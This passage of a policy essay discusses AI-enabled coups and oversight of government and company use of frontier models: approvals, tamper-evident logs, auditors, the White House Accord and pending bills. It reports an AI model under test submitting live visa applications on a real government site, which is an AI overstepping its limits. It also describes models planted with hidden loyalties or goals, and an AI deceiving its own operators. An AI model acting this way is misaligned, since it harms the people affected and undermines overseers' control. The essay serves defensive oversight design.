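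The article gives no example of a model with a hidden loyalty to an American official, so it shows a conflict of interest but not an abuse. It also describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, while a team that could only question the model failed. An outside body with an ordinary account would probably fail too, so the article calls for an evaluator that has much deeper access and answers to Congress.

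Filan suggested that plotters might hesitate because an AI they had trained to deceive everyone else could also be deceiving them. Davidson replied that a company could have better tests than outside auditors and might trust the results. But he accepted that a plotter would probably have to spread the AI through the military faster than rivals spread theirs, and that fear of losing control of it could deter the plotter.

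### Davidson's 10%

Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would control the most powerful AI and that their leaders would want more influence. He was less sure that anyone would take a drastic step such as creating a hidden loyalty, or that it would work. He suggested 40% for each of two uncertain steps, which multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether his total should be higher, since either a president or a company could make the attempt. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, and there is no record of similar events to test it against.

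### Whether wider access would be safer

Giving more people access could reduce the danger of exclusive access, but every additional user could misuse the model or let someone steal it. A model that can find flaws in a government's software can also find them in a hospital's. Davidson and colleagues accept this, and would widely share AI that is good at strategy, give hacking tools first to people who defend important systems, and keep military tools restricted under the supervision of several government bodies. Denying everyone a dangerous capability would also carry a risk, because anyone who got round the safeguards would be the only person to have it.

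Davidson considers AI-enabled coups a greater danger than AI-enabled bioterrorism, though he said he had not compared them in depth. He argued that few people want to kill everyone, while many want more power and some of them will control advanced AI. This is a fair point about motives, but a single terrorist could do enormous harm with one successful attack, while a coup has to succeed at many steps and then survive resistance. The comparison doesn't justify publishing a model that would help someone make a biological weapon.

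There are usually options between giving access to one user and giving it to everybody. Davidson thinks two independent developers would provide much of the protection of broad access, because each could check the other's models for hidden loyalties. Going from one holder to a few adds some risk of theft, but far less than publishing the weights online.

But the additional holders have to be independent of each other. Several agencies can preview a model under the early-access order of June 2026, but they all answer to the President, so adding another agency would do little to check him. An examiner who answered to Congress would be a stronger check, because the President could not simply order them to keep quiet.

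## Proposals to prevent deniable use

Deniable use is arranged so that those responsible can plausibly say they did not order it or know of it, as Poindexter arranged for Reagan in the Iran-Contra affair. An examiner who answers to Congress can check only what somebody has recorded, so reformers want a record of who asked for a model, who agreed and what the model did. They also want someone outside the operation to read that record. Few of their proposals are law, and the main bills in Congress deal mostly with accidents at AI companies, not with the government's deliberate use of models.

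### Rules, approvals and records at the developer

Davidson and colleagues want rules against misuse to apply to a company's executives and the officials who buy its models, as well as to ordinary customers. Some of these rules would go into the model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and that the developer trains it to follow. For example, a model might refuse to help anyone bypass the company's security, even if the chief executive asked. Other rules would go into government contracts, which could give each side a veto over especially dangerous projects.

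Publishing such rules would reveal what a company had promised and give its staff something to cite if they refuse an order. But a company can rewrite its rules, and a powerful customer can punish it for keeping them, as the Pentagon punished Anthropic.

Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people to approve access to a company's helpful-only models, which have no safeguards, or letting staff use them only through an interface that logs and monitors requests. They add that a company could avoid training such models. A second approver is useful partly as a witness. If a chief executive needs a colleague's agreement before lending an unrestricted model to an official, the colleague can ask what it is for, and the executive cannot easily claim later that he knew nothing about it.

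An approver offers much less protection if the person requesting approval can dismiss them for refusing, so at least one approver should answer to somebody else, such as an independent board committee. The company would also have to apply the approval scheme to its researchers' routine retraining of models, because this can change a model's safeguards. Davidson and colleagues think that problem needs more research. Their scheme is still a proposal, but a company could adopt it without waiting for a law.

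Approvals show who obtained a model but not what they did with it. To track that, someone has to log each request and answer, with the user's name and job. Davidson and colleagues recommend reviewing these logs afterwards as well as blocking bad requests at the time, because a search for flaws in a router looks much the same whether the user wants to repair the router or attack it. A reviewer who knows the user's job and reads a month of their requests has a better chance of telling which.

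The user must not be able to alter the log. One standard technique uses a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a text, which changes if anyone alters a single character. Each new entry contains the previous entry's fingerprint, and an independent office stores the latest fingerprint every day. If somebody deletes Tuesday's request on Friday, the fingerprints no longer match. The mismatch shows that someone tampered with the log but does not restore the missing entry, so the independent office also needs a full copy. Davidson and colleagues suggest fingerprinting a model's weights too, to check whether anyone has tampered with the model since training.

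On classified networks, where agencies decide what to record, tamper-evident logs of this kind are still only an idea.

Davidson and colleagues also propose setting up AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. That might expose a plot early, but a model could easily mistake a military exercise for a real coup attempt, so a person would have to check each alert.

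### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Independent auditors could examine a model's weights, training data and code for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues also want the auditors to verify what a company tells outsiders, including whether its redactions are justified. If a company refuses to give the auditors full access, Davidson and colleagues suggest that its own staff do the deepest checks and the auditors do the rest. This arrangement would be weaker, because an executive who had planted a hidden loyalty might also supervise the staff looking for it.

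Occasional audits can miss what happens between visits. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

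An embedded evaluator could discover that a company had trained a special version of its model for an agency, and ask who had approved it. But she might need a security clearance to get an answer, and she could not keep evaluating the model once it was on a classified network. The companies' commitments are also only pledges, so either company could withdraw its own or limit what the evaluator sees.

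### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits". CNA (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies set dates for parts of the accord.

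| Layer | What each company promised | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models in training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure they do not hack systems "in unintended ways" | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
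| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess the same controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

None of the layers mentions government use. The promise to monitor deployed models might cover those a company supplies to an agency, but the stated concern is a model that hacks something by accident. If an agency deliberately used the model to break into a network, the company would not obviously have broken the accord. An auditor could still report that a developer had no way of monitoring its models on classified networks, and a board committee could ask the chief executive to list every special version the company had given to a government.

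The accord has no legal force. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* says that the accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so a company might choose a lenient auditor. It also doesn't appear to apply to the rest of the industry, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Four of the Pentagon's eight suppliers for classified networks, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, did not sign. The accord does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

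The administration also wants companies to report incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the failed contract talks with Anthropic, in charge of designing the process.

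*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reviewed the law in September and found no broad federal requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. In any case, such reports would tell the executive branch about the companies. Finding out what an agency had done with a model would require information about the agency to reach people outside the executive branch.

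### Published rules and yearly counts

Governments could publish more without revealing their operations. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that officials have good reason to review powerful models before release and to keep some technical details secret. But she points out that export controls on encryption used to state the relevant key lengths publicly, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She proposes that officials publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the criteria for early access and a time limit for the review. After that limit, the company could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons.

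De Mooy also proposes that the government report unclassified figures each year on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress and list any waivers publicly. If they kept failing, the scheme would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

Her figures would cover reviews, but agencies could count secret uses in the same way. If an agency reported that it had used models with reduced safeguards in 14 operations one year and 140 the next, a legislator would know to ask what had changed, and a foreign government would learn nothing about the agency's targets. Because the agency would be counting its own operations, an inspector general would have to check the figures against the logs.

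A rule that sent model logs to inspectors general automatically would be stronger than their existing broad rights to see their departments' records, because they would not first have to suspect something. Under 5 U.S.C. 408, the Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operations on national security grounds. The Secretary must then explain this to Congress, so there is a record that an inquiry was blocked.

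Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, as the Pentagon now chooses to do. This limits the damage from a hidden loyalty in any one company's model. But it may not prevent deniable use, because if one supplier refuses an agency, the agency can ask another, much as Israel's defence ministry reportedly moved work from Microsoft to its rivals. The suppliers therefore need a common minimum standard for approvals and records.

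### Research centres as examiners

Because the NSA both helps to write the secret test for powerful models and decides which ones it covers, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would have someone else carry out the testing. It suggests federally funded research and development centres, which universities or non-profit organisations usually run for government agencies. One of them, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, already does secret work for the Pentagon. The process would have five steps:

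1. The agencies named in the order write the classified test.
2. A developer volunteers a model and gives the centre access under confidentiality rules.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and preserves the full logs and the code it used.
4. It reports to the Pentagon whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls short or is undetermined.
5. The NSA's director reads the report and makes the final decision.

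The centres would cost roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards. They would give the government a record that an investigator could compare with the director's decision. If a centre had found a model dangerous and the NSA let it through, or the reverse, the director would have to explain why.

The centres don't depend on AI companies for money but do depend on the Pentagon, which would receive their reports. The proposal doesn't send the reports to Congress, and it covers what a model can do rather than how an agency uses it. It would work better against careless or biased assessments than against secret misuse.

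The same proposal would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for "trusted partners" after public consultation. The government's cybersecurity agency set up a similar partnership with industry in 2021 without publishing clear criteria for membership, and the agency's advisory committee later told it to be more open. Both parts of the proposal are still only ideas.

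### Disclosure, court review and an override

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls for stricter limits. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the June controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it wants Congress to define that power in law and make it subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly congressional override. These conditions would apply "regardless of the authority used", so a president could not avoid them by using export controls instead.

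The Center gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and turn down its Democratic counterpart. The Democrats could sue only if they knew about the decision, so disclosure would have to come first. Judges might still defer to the President on national security, as the appeals court largely did over Anthropic. A president could also veto the law. The example shows what officials could hide under the present secrecy, but the Center offers no evidence that anything like it has happened.

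### What Congress is considering

A short amendment to the rules on notifying Congress could require officials to name any AI model they used in a secret operation, its supplier and any safeguards removed for the operation. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing sensitive information about frontier AI with several legislators from every major party.

Control over funding gives Congress more leverage than being notified does. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate's version of the 2027 defence policy bill restricts some Pentagon officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Congress could apply similar pressure until an agency produced its model logs. Obvious places for such a condition would be the 2027 intelligence authorisation bill and the Senate's defence spending bill, which the Senate Appropriations Committee says would provide nearly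 $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A condition on spending would also have to cover free models, as Oakland's surveillance ordinance does.

Legislators would also need staff who can understand the logs. Senator Rockefeller could not ask an engineer about the NSA programme in 2003, and Davidson and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in the legislature for this work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cross-party group of House members formed an AI safety caucus in November that intends to help Congress respond to incidents. But a caucus is an informal group without subpoena power, and its members don't gain access to secret files by joining.

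The bills under discussion mostly address other problems. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft of June 2026, was split up instead of becoming a single bill, and none of the pieces had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Two provisions in the draft might help with oversight of government. One would have Congress's auditor evaluate federal agencies' progress in adopting AI (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*), and the other would protect whistleblowers (Mondaq, *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, 2026).

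The draft's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would make developers publish information about their strongest models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without her Republican co-author.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. Commerce would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious ones. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists theft of a model's weights and attempts by a model to evade human oversight as reportable incidents. An agency's authorised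 use of a model for an attack would probably not count, because nothing would have gone wrong from the developer's point of view.

The 2027 defence policy bill comes closest to covering government use. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House version would create a programme to track problems with AI throughout the Pentagon, from procurement to operation. The programme might detect a model that picked the wrong target, but whether it would detect an official deliberately misusing a model depends on how the Pentagon defines a problem. The committee's version would also speed up the approval of new models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The House passed its bill in July, the Senate stalled, and on 1 December lawmakers were still arguing over the final text.

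Any of these bills not passed before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but with 56 Senate seats they will still need Republican votes to reach the 60 required for most laws, and President Trump can veto what they pass. Committees can issue subpoenas without Republican votes or the president's approval, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts hearings and demands for documents early in the year. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, though the request is not binding.

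Their agenda also includes federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports a letter in which 27 House Democrats ask 12 Department of Homeland Security suppliers about their contracts, data policies and non-disclosure agreements. Most of the other promises from late November concern Nvidia and its chip exports. ARI's coalition wants Congress to see the full early-access framework before writing its own rules.

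According to National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress*, investigators may turn to companies if the administration refuses to hand over documents, because companies risk more by refusing. This makes written approvals kept by a developer more useful, since a committee might obtain the company's copy of a request that the agency would not release.

### One request under two sets of rules

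Suppose a US intelligence agency wants to disable the computers of a foreign shipping firm that carries weapons for a hostile government, while hiding US involvement. The public version of a frontier model refuses to write the attack code, so the agency asks the developer for a version with reduced safeguards. The table shows how this request would be handled under present rules and under a combination of the proposals.

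| Stage | Present rules | With the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An official can phone the chief executive; if the model is free, nobody has to write down what it is for | A written request states the purpose, the version and an end date |
| Approval | The company's own policy decides who must agree; the President signs a finding, which need not mention the model | Two people at the company agree, one of whom the chief executive cannot dismiss; the finding names the model, and the inspector general gets a copy of the request |
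| Payment | The company lends the model and waives any claim to payment, so no new item appears in the budget | The agency reports the loan to the intelligence committees as if it had paid |
| Use | The agency installs the model on a classified network and decides what to log | Each officer signs in by name, and the inspector general holds a second copy of the log |
| Review | The committees can ask for records, but may not know that there was a model to ask about | Technical staff compare the log with the finding; access ends after 90 days unless the same people renew it |

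Suppose that a month later, an officer at the agency uses the model to break into an American journalist's phone. Under present rules, his superior could say she had obtained the model only for the shipping firm. The developer could say it thought the agency wanted the model for tests. Both might be telling the truth, and an investigator might find no document showing whether they were.

Under the proposals, the log would record the attack on the phone under the officer's name, and the finding would show that nobody had authorised it. The President would have to report the illegal activity to the intelligence committees, as the law already requires. The log would not record a spoken order from the superior, so she might still escape blame. But she could no longer claim that the agency had never had such a model, and the officer would have a strong reason to testify about any order he received.

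### Leaks, delay and captured overseers

Each additional person who knows a secret can leak it, and a complete log of an agency's hacking requests would be valuable to a foreign spy. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list similar risks from outside evaluators, including stolen passwords, copied models and access that continues after the work ends. They recommend giving each evaluator only the access that the task requires, for a limited time. The project was supported by Google and drew on 39 experts. It did not cover government regulators, but the same principle applies to inspectors. Someone who checks how an agency used a model needs the log but not the model's weights, and she can read the log inside the agency's building without taking a copy.

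Delay is a serious objection in an emergency, because an agency might lose its chance to act while waiting for a second signature. Approvals for models could follow the emergency rule for covert action, which allows 48 hours for the paperwork. An agency would need approval to obtain a version of a model, but not for each use, so an officer under attack would not have to request it. For tests before release, the Federation of American Scientists' proposal concedes that research centres would add time, but argues that the delay is manageable because they already have contracts, secure buildings and trained staff.

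The hardest objection is that the overseers may serve the people they oversee. A company chooses and pays its auditor, the Pentagon funds the research centres, and the President can dismiss most inspectors general. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They reply that nobody acting alone can remove them all, and that a leader may never consider seizing power unless a clear opportunity appears. They also argue that even powerful leaders have reason to accept limits, because they cannot be sure who will hold power next.

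Their reply is more convincing if the overseers depend on different people for their positions. A president could dismiss an inspector general, but not a company's directors or the opposition's members of the intelligence committees. If both parties' members had an equal right to read the logs, a committee chairman loyal to the president could refuse to hold a hearing but could not keep the other party's members from knowing what the agency had done.
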